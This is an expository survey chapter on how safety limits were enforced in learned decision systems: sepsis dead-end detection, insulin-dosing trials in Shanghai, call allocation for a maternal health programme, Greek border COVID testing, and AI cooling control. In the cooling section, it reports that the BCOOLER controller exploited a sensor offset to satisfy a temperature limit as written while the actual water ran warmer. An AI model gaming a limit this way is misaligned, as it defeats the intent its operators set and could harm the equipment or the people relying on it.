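Ruling out a treatment that often ends badly may require less than choosing the best treatment, which requires good estimates for all of them. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever clinicians do next. Its method is designed to identify treatments that lead to such states. The last chance to prevent harm can come well before the harm occurs, as with a reservoir before a storm.

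Let $P(s,a)$ be the probability that treatment $a$ in state $s$ leads directly to death or to a dead-end. The "security condition" requires

$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1-P(s,a).$$

If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end, the policy may use it at most 20% of the time.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the method gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The highest achievable value after a treatment, $Q_D^*(s,a)$, is then minus the lowest possible probability of death. For example, a value of −0.8 means that at least 80% of patients would die even with the best later care. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy meets the security condition if

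$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a).$$

This condition limits each treatment separately, so the total risk can still be very high. Suppose there are 25 possible treatments, one perfectly safe and 24 with a 95% chance of leading to a dead-end. The condition lets the policy use each dangerous treatment up to 5% of the time. A policy could never use the safe treatment and pick each of the others with probability $1/24$, or 4.2%. It would satisfy the condition, yet 95% of its patients would reach a dead-end or die. A mask would prevent this by removing high-risk treatments from the list.

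Fatemi and colleagues applied their method to 19,611 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with records averaged over four-hour periods. For each of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, one neural network estimated the lowest possible probability of death and another estimated the highest possible probability of recovery. They raised a "red flag" when the estimated probability of death was above 25% and that of recovery was below 75%. These thresholds best separated survivors from non-survivors, but death is far from certain at these levels, so a flag indicates high risk and does not prove a dead-end.

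Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours, it identified 2.7% of these patients as already in a dead-end, along with 0.2% of survivors. If these rates apply to the whole test group of 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, the method identified about eight patients who died and five survivors as being in a dead-end. More than a third of the patients whose deaths were supposed to be unavoidable would then have survived.

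The flags usually came 4 to 8 hours after the estimates had begun to worsen, and the networks rated other available treatments as safer than the ones clinicians gave. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that better choices might have prevented some deterioration. The records are not enough to confirm this, since doctors may have chosen aggressive treatment because they already knew the patient was getting worse. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to review the treatments it flagged. Fatemi later co-authored a 2024 study of warfarin dosing, the only one of the 50 studies in the review by Frost and colleagues that explicitly modelled irregular times between decisions.

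The records' definition of death includes patients whose doctors disconnected life support or who asked for treatment to stop. If doctors tend to stop treating patients with a certain pattern of test results, those patients will die, and the program will learn that the pattern is a dead-end even if some of them could have recovered. If doctors then withdrew treatment because of the program's flags, the resulting deaths would seem to confirm the flags. Fatemi and colleagues intend the flags as warnings that a patient needs immediate attention, and say that nobody should use them on their own to exclude patients from treatment.

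## Trials with patients

In 2022, physicians at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai treated patients with insulin doses recommended by a reinforcement learning program. The program, RL-DITR, is for people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained it on inpatient records and then tested it on 16 people, as they report in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023).

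### RL-DITR

RL-DITR combines a patient model, trained on the records to predict glucose at seven points in the day, with a policy trained to choose doses for the patients that model simulates. Each reading earns a reward between −1 and 1, and anything below 70 mg/dL earns −1. Low readings are therefore penalised rather than ruled out, and a reading of 69 gets the same penalty as one of 30. The program also multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step into the future, so a low reading a day (seven steps) ahead counts only $0.9^7$, or 48%, as much as one now.

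The patient model was too imprecise to support a hard limit on low glucose. Its average error was 2.1 mmol/L (38 mg/dL), so a typical error could mean forecasting 105 mg/dL when the true value would be 67. Training also included a term that pulled the policy towards the doses clinicians had given. On held-out records, its doses differed from the clinicians' by 1.1 units on average. Staying close to existing practice probably made the program safer to try on patients but left less room to improve on that practice.

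In the trial, each patient received doses based on RL-DITR's recommendations for up to five days. Between the first and last 24 hours, mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) to 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL). Time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below range hardly changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%.

The trial had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of this improvement came from the program. The patients were in hospital because their glucose was poorly controlled, and they received standard meals, seven finger-prick tests a day and regular dose adjustments there. Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed by assuming that glucose would fall by 2.5 mmol/L, based on what clinicians achieve when they adjust insulin themselves, and it fell by the same amount under RL-DITR.

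### A randomised trial of a different program

A larger trial from the same group of hospitals tested a different program from RL-DITR, called iNCDSS. According to the trial's *Study protocol*, iNCDSS uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to imitate the doses of senior physicians. It has no reward and does not plan ahead, so it is not reinforcement learning. The trial is good evidence about learned dosing under supervision, but it cannot confirm the results of RL-DITR.

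Chen, Chen and colleagues had already tried iNCDSS on 23 inpatients, without a control group, in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (2023). Daily glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L, more than under RL-DITR. The patients were different, so the larger fall does not show that iNCDSS is the better program, but glucose can clearly fall a lot without reinforcement learning.

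In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 inpatients at three Shanghai hospitals to five days of insulin dosing by either iNCDSS or senior physicians, who each had more than ten years of experience in endocrinology.

The trial was designed to show that iNCDSS was "non-inferior" to the physicians, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin of 6 percentage points of time in range, or 86 minutes a day. Time in range averaged 76.4% with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the physicians. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in favour of iNCDSS, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. The program therefore met the criterion, though it could still be worse than the physicians by up to about 39 minutes a day.

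### Patients hidden by the averages

The trial averaged each patient's time in range over five days, then averaged the results across patients. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.4 percentage points in the iNCDSS group. If they were normally distributed, about one patient in six spent less than 60% of the time in range. Readings of 185 mg/dL and 45 mg/dL also count equally as out of range.

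The figures for glucose below 54 mg/dL, which the trial counted as clinically significant, illustrate the problem. The median patient in the iNCDSS group spent 0.0% of the time below this level, and three quarters of patients spent at most 0.4%. However, the mean times in the other glucose ranges add up to 99.4%, which leaves a mean of roughly 0.6% below 54. This is higher than the value for three quarters of patients, so a minority must account for most of the time. Allowing for rounding, the quarter of patients with the most time below 54 averaged something like 15 to 40 minutes a day there. A similar calculation for the physicians' patients gives a similar result, so the program does not seem to have caused these low readings. But some patients in both groups would have broken a hard limit of 54 mg/dL.

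### Limits on doses and on who took part

RL-DITR had a step-wise limit, since it could choose only doses from 1 to 40 units. For most patients, a maximum of 40 units is too high to give much protection. In the randomised trial, three quarters of the iNCDSS group received less than 36 units a day, but RL-DITR could in principle recommend 40 in one injection.

A tighter limit would be easy to add. Wang and colleagues compared RL-DITR with standard clinical rules that limit each increase in a long-acting or premixed dose to 6 units. If a mask applied the same limit to RL-DITR, a patient on 14 units could receive at most 20 at the next adjustment. The physician could still approve a larger increase for a good reason.

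The *Study protocol* for iNCDSS gives no maximum dose. Its main automatic trigger is a finger-prick glucose reading below 54 mg/dL or above 360 mg/dL, after which two independent chief physicians review the program's recommendation. If they disagree with it, the patient leaves the trial and physicians take over the dosing. Because the review starts only after such a reading, it can prevent a second bad dose but not the first.

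Commercial automated insulin pumps rely more on fixed rules. They commonly let a clinician or user set a maximum dose, and many stop background insulin when sensor readings show or predict low glucose. The pump cannot exceed the maximum, but stopping insulin cannot guarantee safe glucose levels. In the simulations described earlier, such rules prevented most, but not all, episodes of low glucose.

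The Shanghai patients received insulin by injection instead of by pump, and a long-acting dose can't be stopped once it has been injected. They wore continuous glucose sensors, but the physicians did not use the readings to choose treatment, and the sensor alarms were off in RL-DITR's trial. This helped isolate the effect of the recommendations, but neither trial tested an automatic response to falling glucose.

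Much of the protection came from choosing suitable patients. Both trials required patients to have an HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, of between 7% and 11%. They excluded pregnant women, people due to have surgery and people with acute complications of diabetes. The randomised trial also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease or severe infections. Kidney disease matters particularly because it can slow the body's removal of insulin, so an ordinary dose lasts too long. Patients in that trial also stopped taking sulfonylureas, diabetes drugs that can themselves cause low glucose.

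Ying and colleagues screened 305 people and enrolled 149, all in specialist diabetes wards. The trial did not include patients whose glucose was high because of acute stress or steroid treatment. Using the program throughout a hospital would therefore involve a considerable distribution shift towards patients whose insulin needs change quickly and are harder to predict.

### The physician's approval

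Physicians reviewed every dose that iNCDSS recommended and adopted 752 of 760, or 98.9%. For RL-DITR, a physician confirmed the doses twice a day, and the adoption rate was 90.2%.

The average results in the randomised trial mostly reflect the program's own doses, because replacing eight of them could hardly affect the mean time in range for 75 patients. Those replacements could have had a larger effect on rare harm. If each rejected dose would have caused severely low blood sugar in a different patient, the program alone would have severely harmed 11% of the group. That is an extreme assumption, and the physicians may have rejected some doses for minor reasons. But the safety record reflects the physicians' checks as well as the program's doses, especially for RL-DITR, where physicians rejected almost one recommendation in ten.

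Suppose that one recommendation in 500 is dangerous and physicians catch 80% of these. One in 2,500 then reaches a patient, and there is a 74% chance that none does in the trial's 760 recommendations. Without the physicians, that chance would be only 22%. A program that is too dangerous to use unsupervised could therefore easily complete a supervised trial without any patient receiving a dangerous dose.

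A high adoption rate may mean that the doses were good or that the physicians had stopped checking them carefully. Before the trial of RL-DITR, endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its treatment plans twice, at least two weeks apart. They adopted 77.5% of the plans in the second review, considerably more than in the first. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. Because the plans had not improved between reviews, the increase is also a reason to test whether the physicians would still notice a bad plan.

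*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined how a program's dosing advice affects clinicians. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 past cases. Seeing the program's dose raised their confidence from 7.2 to 7.8 on a ten-point scale but did not significantly improve their accuracy. When explanations were added, confidence rose to 8.5, and the average error, measured against an expert panel, was 0.89 units, compared with 1.14 without any help. Junior clinicians benefited most.

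In another ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones. The benefit shrank or reversed, and junior clinicians were again the most affected. The researchers did not falsify the recommended doses, so the experiment does not measure how often clinicians would catch a dangerous dose.

The pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) tested the effect of wrong advice, though on skin lesions rather than insulin doses. General practitioners assessed the lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI results. When these results were wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct treatment plans by 29, while the doctors became more confident. An insulin specialist who knows the patient may well do better. Still, a hospital that relies on physicians to enforce a safety limit needs to know how many bad doses they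 let through, which adoption rates do not measure.

### How much "no severe hypoglycaemia" can prove

Neither trial recorded a severe low, which both defined as a finger-prick reading below about 40 mg/dL or an episode in which the patient needed help from someone else. If the true probability per patient is $p$, the chance of seeing no event in $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

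$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The upper bound on the rate of severe hypoglycemia is 17% for the 16 patients who used RL-DITR and 4% for the 75 who used iNCDSS. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 47% chance that none of 75 patients had an episode. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients with no severe hypoglycemia.

These bounds apply to a stay of about five days. The iNCDSS group contributed at most 375 days of treatment, so the upper bound is 0.8% per day. At that rate, a patient would have about three severe lows a year. The real rate is probably far lower, but the evidence for this comes from general experience with insulin in type 2 diabetes, not from the trial.

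The calculation also assumes that the trial recorded every event. In the randomised trial, nurses or patients tested glucose before meals and at bedtime, and the safety counts used these readings. A severe glucose low during the night would have counted only if somebody noticed that the patient needed help.

The physicians' group had no severe lows either, so the trial does not show which form of dosing is safer in this respect. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the risk, from 1 to 2 per 1,000 patients. No hospital is likely to run such a trial for one dosing program. Monitoring after approval could eventually cover that many patients, if hospitals record rejected recommendations as well as the doses given.

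### Other trials of learned insulin dosing

A review by Frost and colleagues found that trials of reinforcement learning policies in patients remain rare. In *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) tested a program for 16 weeks on 15 adults with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin several times a day. People tend to need more insulin for high-fat meals and less when they exercise after eating, but the size of the adjustment differs from person to person.

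According to the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, participants calculated their doses with a phone app and received adjusted dosing parameters every week. Weekly adjustment allows only about 16 changes per patient but leaves time to look at the results before the next one.

Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 5.3% to 1.8% after high-fat meals, and from 5.3% to 1.4% after meals followed by exercise. A safety limit is meant to control this outcome, so these results are encouraging, and they cover a much longer period than five days in hospital. However, this trial also had no control group, and the participants may have become better at managing their diabetes over four months of close attention.

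The randomised evidence comes from other kinds of program. The review *Utility and precision evidence of technology* (2023) found two multicentre trials of decision support for type 1 diabetes. Nimri and colleagues followed 122 insulin pump users for six months and found an automated system non-inferior to physicians on time in range. Bisio and colleagues found no significant improvement in 80 people over three months. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a program that uses Bayesian statistics. A trial registered with ISRCTN compares mealtime insulin doses suggested by an algorithm with doses set by endocrinologists, and in that trial too a physician can override each suggestion.

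## Systems used in health programmes, border screening and building cooling

The insulin trials in Shanghai lasted days, but some learned systems have run for months or years. They decide whom to phone, whom to test for a virus or how to run a cooling plant, so one bad decision usually does less harm than a wrong dose of insulin.

### Restless bandits and Whittle's index

Even if all that matters about each of the 200,000 women in ARMMAN's programme is whether she currently listens to the automated messages, the programme can be in any of $2^{200{,}000}$ states, far too many for exact planning. In restless bandit problems like this one, $N$ people, sites or machines keep changing by themselves, and at most $K$ can get attention at once:

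$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{i,t}\le K\quad\text{in every week }t,$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is 1 if person $i$ gets a call in week $t$ and 0 otherwise. The model assumes that people change independently of each other, so only this limit links them.

In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed a way to separate them. As the review *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) explains, he replaced the strict limit with an average one, so that the plan only has to average $K$ calls a week over the long run. This is an expectation constraint, which a Lagrangian method can handle by adding a penalty for each call. Once the penalty is fixed, the decision to call one woman no longer depends on the others, and the large problem splits into $N$ small ones.

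A woman's Whittle index is the price at which calling her and leaving her alone are equally good. Take a woman who is not listening. Let $p$ be the probability that she listens next week without a call, $q$ the probability with a call, and $h$ the probability that she keeps listening from one week to the next once she has started. If calls make no difference to women who already listen, and later weeks count as much as this one, her index is

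$$W=\frac{q-p}{1-(h-p)}.$$

With $p=0.1$, $q=0.4$ and $h=0.9$, the call raises her chance of listening next week by 30 percentage points. A woman who listens now can expect to listen for $1/(1-0.8)=5$ more weeks than one who does not, so the call adds $0.3\times 5=1.5$ weeks of listening on average. Another woman often misses messages but tends to resume listening without a call, with $p=0.6$, $q=0.9$ and $h=0.9$. A call has the same immediate effect on her, but her index is only 0.43 because she would probably have listened again soon anyway.

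A rule that looks only one week ahead would rate these two women equally. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) found that such a rule could do worse than choosing at random in simulations with women of both kinds.

### From an average limit to a weekly one

Under the average limit, the best plan is to call every woman whose index exceeds a threshold, so the number of calls can vary from week to week. Suppose the staff can make 100 calls a week, and a network fault makes many women stop listening at once. The plan might require 180 calls this week and 20 the next, which meets the average limit but exceeds the weekly limit in the first week.

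*Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to ignore the price and call only the $K$ women with the highest indices. This keeps the staff within the weekly limit every week but delays some calls. Suppose all 200 women in the example have an index of 1.5 and nobody gets a second call. Eighty of them have to wait. A week later, 8 of the 80 have started listening by themselves, and the staff can call the other 72 as well as the 20 new cases. Compared with calling all 80 at once, the delay loses $8\times 1.5=12$ weeks of listening, out of 300 for the whole group. The 8 calls left over can go to women with lower indices, which makes up for part of the loss. The loss is larger if women who wait tend to leave the programme for good.

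The ranking is also no longer guaranteed to be the best possible plan, as *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (2008) points out. The relaxed plan still gives an upper bound, because no plan that respects the weekly limit can achieve more. According to *Restless Bandits with Many Arms* (2021), Weber and Weiss showed in 1990 that, even when the budget grows with the number of people, the total gap between the ranking and this bound grows in proportion to that number in some problems, so the gap per person never disappears.

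*Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) attributes much of the difficulty to using a single penalty for all time. With a separate penalty on calls for each week, a planner could raise the penalty in the week of the network fault until the plan included only 100 calls on average. For problems with a fixed end date, *Restless Bandits with Many Arms* gives policies whose total loss grows at most with the square root of the number of people. With a hundred times as many people, the bound on the loss per person would fall to a tenth.

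### Field trials with ARMMAN

Mate and colleagues tested Whittle's method on 23,003 women who had registered with ARMMAN in early 2021. They randomly assigned the women to three groups. One group received only the automated messages, although any woman could still request a call. In each of the other two groups, health workers called about 225 women a week for seven weeks. The women to be called were chosen by Whittle index in one group and by enrolment date in the other. The callers did not know which group a woman belonged to.

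The researchers counted a woman as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Their main measure was the drop in the number of engaged women since the start, summed over all the weeks, so one woman who stops listening can be counted several times.

A later trial, described in *Decisions and Deployment*, compared two ways of learning the index. The "two-stage" method trains a neural network to predict each woman's behaviour as accurately as possible, then ranks the women. "Decision-focused learning" trains the network to maximise the listening its ranking would produce, even if this makes the individual predictions less accurate. The trial had three groups of 3,000 women. One group received no calls, and the other two each received 300 calls a week for six weeks.

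| Trial | How staff chose whom to call | Calls | Drops in engagement prevented | Prevented per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Whittle index | about 1,575 | 622 (32%) | 39 |
| First | Date of enrolment | about 1,575 | 101 (5%) | 6 |
| Second | Index, two-stage learning | 1,800 | 181 (10%) | 10 |
| Second | Index, decision-focused learning | 1,800 | 560 (31%) | 31 |

In the first trial, the improvement over making no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044). The improvement over calling by date of enrolment was large but less certain (p = 0.098), although Mate and colleagues call it significant at a threshold of 0.1. Learning the model first and ranking afterwards prevented 32% of drops in the first trial but only 10% in the second.

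Decision-focused learning relies on off-policy evaluation during training. A randomised trial then tested the resulting policy on real people, which most of the studies of hospital records did not do.

### Deployment and effects on health

ARMMAN began using the system, SAHELI, in April 2022, and the project ended in the summer of 2025. At the start of each week, SAHELI ranked the women, and an app divided the calls among health workers according to their availability. *Decisions and Deployment* reports that more than 350,000 mothers benefited. At 1,000 calls a week, the staff could have made only about 170,000 calls in that time, so the total presumably includes women whom SAHELI ranked but nobody called.

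Listening to the messages is meant to improve health, so *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the calls changed behaviour. The study randomised 34,453 women from three monthly groups of new registrations into two halves. The system chose women to call in one half and made a matching list of women in the other, who were not called. Interviewers who did not know the assignments later questioned 701 women who had received a call and 850 from the matching list.

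In the first two monthly groups, 30.6% of the women who got a call were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4% of the others (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). The clearest difference was in the answers about the baby's birth weight, where 83.6% and 76.6% were scored as correct (p = 0.008). Dasgupta and colleagues interpret this as better knowledge, but the difference is in the babies' weights. An answer counted as correct if the baby weighed 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms, and about 99% of women in both groups said they knew the weight.

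These results are weak evidence of a health benefit. Dasgupta and colleagues compared 22 answers and found no significant difference in most of them. If the calls had no effect and the answers were independent, there would still be a 16% chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.008. The third monthly group showed no significant differences, which the researchers attribute to its already high level of listening. Of the 4,495 women the system chose to call, the survey left out the 1,026 who had not answered, while the matching list still included women who would not have answered. This could skew the comparison, because such women may also be less careful about supplements.

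### Women who do not get a call

Whittle's index directs calls to women who are likely to respond, who are not necessarily those who most need help. In the first week of Mate and colleagues' trial, all the calls chosen by index went to women who were not listening, compared with 64% of the calls chosen by date of enrolment. But the women chosen by index came from only four of the 40 clusters into which the researchers had sorted women by expected behaviour, while those chosen by date of enrolment came from 20. Under the index, a woman whose cluster rarely responds to calls could wait indefinitely, whereas calling by date of enrolment would eventually reach her.

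Reserving some calls for women in order of enrolment would guarantee everyone a turn. But based on the first trial, every 100 calls reassigned this way would lead to about 33 more drops in engagement.

Fixed rules exclude other women before the ranking begins. In both the deployed system and Dasgupta and colleagues' study, each woman could get only one such call, and she must have answered an automated message in the previous four weeks, to show that her number still worked. In the study, removing inactive women left 19,970 of the 34,453 who had registered. Some of the other 42% had probably changed their numbers, but the rule also excludes women who have stopped answering, and they are the least engaged with the programme.

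### Testing travellers at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened its borders with far too few COVID-19 tests for all arriving travellers. A system called Eva chose whom to test at 40 airports, seaports and land crossings from 6 August until the end of the tourist season. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that Eva allocated about 5,400 tests a day in August and September, enough for about 17% of arrivals.

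Each port had its own daily limit, which health officials set according to the available nurses, laboratories and transport. If $T_{xe}$ is the number of tests for travellers of type $x$ at port $e$, the allocation had to satisfy

$$\sum_x T_{xe}\le B_e\quad\text{and}\quad T_{xe}\le A_{xe},$$

where $B_e$ is the port's budget for the day and $A_{xe}$ the number of such travellers due to arrive. A traveller's type was usually just the country of origin, and sometimes a region.

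Eva estimated the infection rate for each type from about two weeks of recent results. Infections were rare, at around 2 in 1,000 travellers, so a single positive result from a small country could be misleading. Eva moved each estimate towards the average for all types, and moved it further when there were few tests. For example, one positive among 50 tests is a rate of 20 per 1,000. If the average is given the weight of 450 further tests at 2 per 1,000, the estimate becomes $(1+0.9)/500$, or 3.8 per 1,000.

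Eva ranked types of traveller by an "optimistic Gittins index", which combines a type's estimated infection rate with the value of learning more about it. If it had tested only the types with the highest estimates, it would soon have had no recent data on the others and could have missed a sudden outbreak. Some officials at first thought tests on apparently safe travellers were a waste, until the researchers showed them how uncertain the estimates were.

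Laboratories took one or two days to return results. Without a correction, this delay could lead Eva to explore too much, because it would keep allocating tests to a type of traveller whose infection rate was uncertain until the first results arrived. The researchers solved this by reducing the uncertainty as soon as Eva allocated a test, as if the expected result had already come back. On data from 1 September, Eva would have tested more than half the travellers from a country with 0.54 infections per 1,000 without this correction, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. With it, Eva tested very few travellers from the country with the lower rate and nearly everyone from the other.

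Eva fixed the allocation each morning because some remote ports had unreliable internet connections. It assigned tests one at a time to the highest-ranked traveller type that still had untested travellers, and stopped when the budgets or the travellers ran out. It also held back some tests at ports that had few left, in case they were needed for rarer types.

### How much Eva gained over random testing

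Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues estimate in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* that Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have in August and September. The ratio fell to 1.36 in October, when there were fewer travellers and Greece could test 31% of them, compared with 18% in the peak season. Targeting helps less as the share of travellers who can be tested rises, and makes no difference if everyone is tested.

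Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, so the researchers estimated what it would have found using inverse propensity weighting. This gives each case that Eva found a weight equal to the rate of random testing divided by the rate at which Eva tested that type of traveller. Suppose a port has 1,000 arrivals and 200 tests. Eva tests all 100 travellers of a risky type and finds 4 infections, then tests 100 of the other 900 and finds 1. Random testing would reach 20% of arrivals, so the 4 cases count as $4\times 0.2=0.8$ and the single case counts as $0.2/(100/900)=1.8$. Random testing would have found about 2.6 cases, so Eva's 5 are 1.9 times as many.

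This calculation is more reliable than similar ones from hospital records because Eva set the testing rates for each type of traveller, so they are known, and each traveller involves only one decision. But as the example shows, rare finds in seldom-tested groups can strongly affect the result. For the peak season, Bastani and colleagues estimate that random testing would have yielded 54.1% as much as Eva, plus or minus 8.7 points, so Eva's yield was about 1.6 to 2.2 times that of random testing.

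A fairer comparison is with rules that target tests using each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests, which would have been the obvious alternative. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these rules in the peak season, but only 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October.

There was a hard limit on tests, but none on the number of infected people who entered untested. To reduce that number, Greece relied partly on "grey-listing", which required travellers from certain countries to test negative before they arrived. Eva suggested countries to grey-list, but officials decided, because the rule cut travel from a listed country by about 39%. Bastani and colleagues estimate that early grey-listing kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva found.

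### Cooling in data centres

Cooling systems can reduce energy use only within limits on temperatures, water flows and equipment. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that directly controlled cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and picked the one that would use the least energy within the safety limits.

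The system first discarded any action whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It then checked the chosen action against the operators' limits, and a separate local controller checked it again before carrying it out. If the system violated a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, with ordinary rules as a backup. Operators could also take over at any time. Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some energy savings for safety.

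Cooling was 12% more efficient when the system started and about 30% more efficient after nine months, compared with past performance rather than a control group. Gamble and Gao do not say how often the system broke a limit or handed over control.

It is also debatable whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it, because no public primary source confirms that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. However, a later DeepMind paper describes its reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres.

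### Cooling in commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested a system called BCOOLER on the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps.

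It had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. The limits on settings were hard. BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied all of them and never considered any others. For the sensor limits it had to rely on predictions from ten neural networks. It kept an action only if

$$\mu+\sigma\le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ measures how much the networks disagree, and $u$ is the limit. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F. A predicted 44.2°F passes if $\sigma$ is 0.5 but fails if $\sigma$ is 1. This margin is fairly thin. Even if $\sigma$ described the true error perfectly and errors were normally distributed, an action that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time.

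Luo and colleagues used fixed rules instead of BCOOLER to choose how many chillers to run. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once in two hours, and BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. If no combination of settings passed the checks, or if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the building's ordinary controller took over until a person switched BCOOLER back on.

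Over three months at each site, BCOOLER and the ordinary controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. The savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment ran close to its maximum and there was little choice in how to run it. The engineers had tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger in a typical building.

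BCOOLER broke some sensor limits, at a rate Luo and colleagues describe as comparable to the ordinary controller's. Both controllers broke certain limits because the engineers had set them too tightly, and the researchers and Trane relaxed some of these during the project. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to write down every limit in advance. The record therefore shows only that BCOOLER was about as safe as normal operation.

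A limit on a sensor reading is also reliable only if the sensor is accurate. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main pipe, where a limit of 45°F applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave a reading of 45°F in the main pipe. This saved energy and respected the limit as written. If the main pipe's sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm.

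*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still describes this evidence in 2026 as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### What enforced the limits

| System | Limit | What enforced it | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAHELI | Calls per week | The list stopped at staff capacity | Certain |
| SAHELI | One call per woman | A fixed rule removed her from later lists | Certain |
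| Eva | Tests per port per day | Allocation stopped at the budget | Certain |
| BCOOLER | 59 limits on settings | A filter ran before the program chose | Certain, if the limits were written correctly |
| BCOOLER | 24 limits on sensor readings | Learned predictions, with ordinary control as a fallback | Sometimes broken |

In four of these five cases, the limit would have held however badly the learned component performed. BCOOLER's sensor limits were the only ones that depended on learned predictions and the only ones with recorded violations.

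People set the budgets, decided who was eligible and chose when to relax a limit or return to ordinary control, but they did not approve each decision the way physicians approved insulin doses.

Most of the limits also applied to each step separately, so the systems rarely had to save part of a budget for later. The cap of one call per woman did apply to a running total, but it was very simple. The cooling plants had a more demanding rule of this kind, which required the chillers to share running time in certain proportions over several weeks. Luo and colleagues let the ordinary controller decide the order in which chillers switched on, because planning it would have required predictions weeks ahead.
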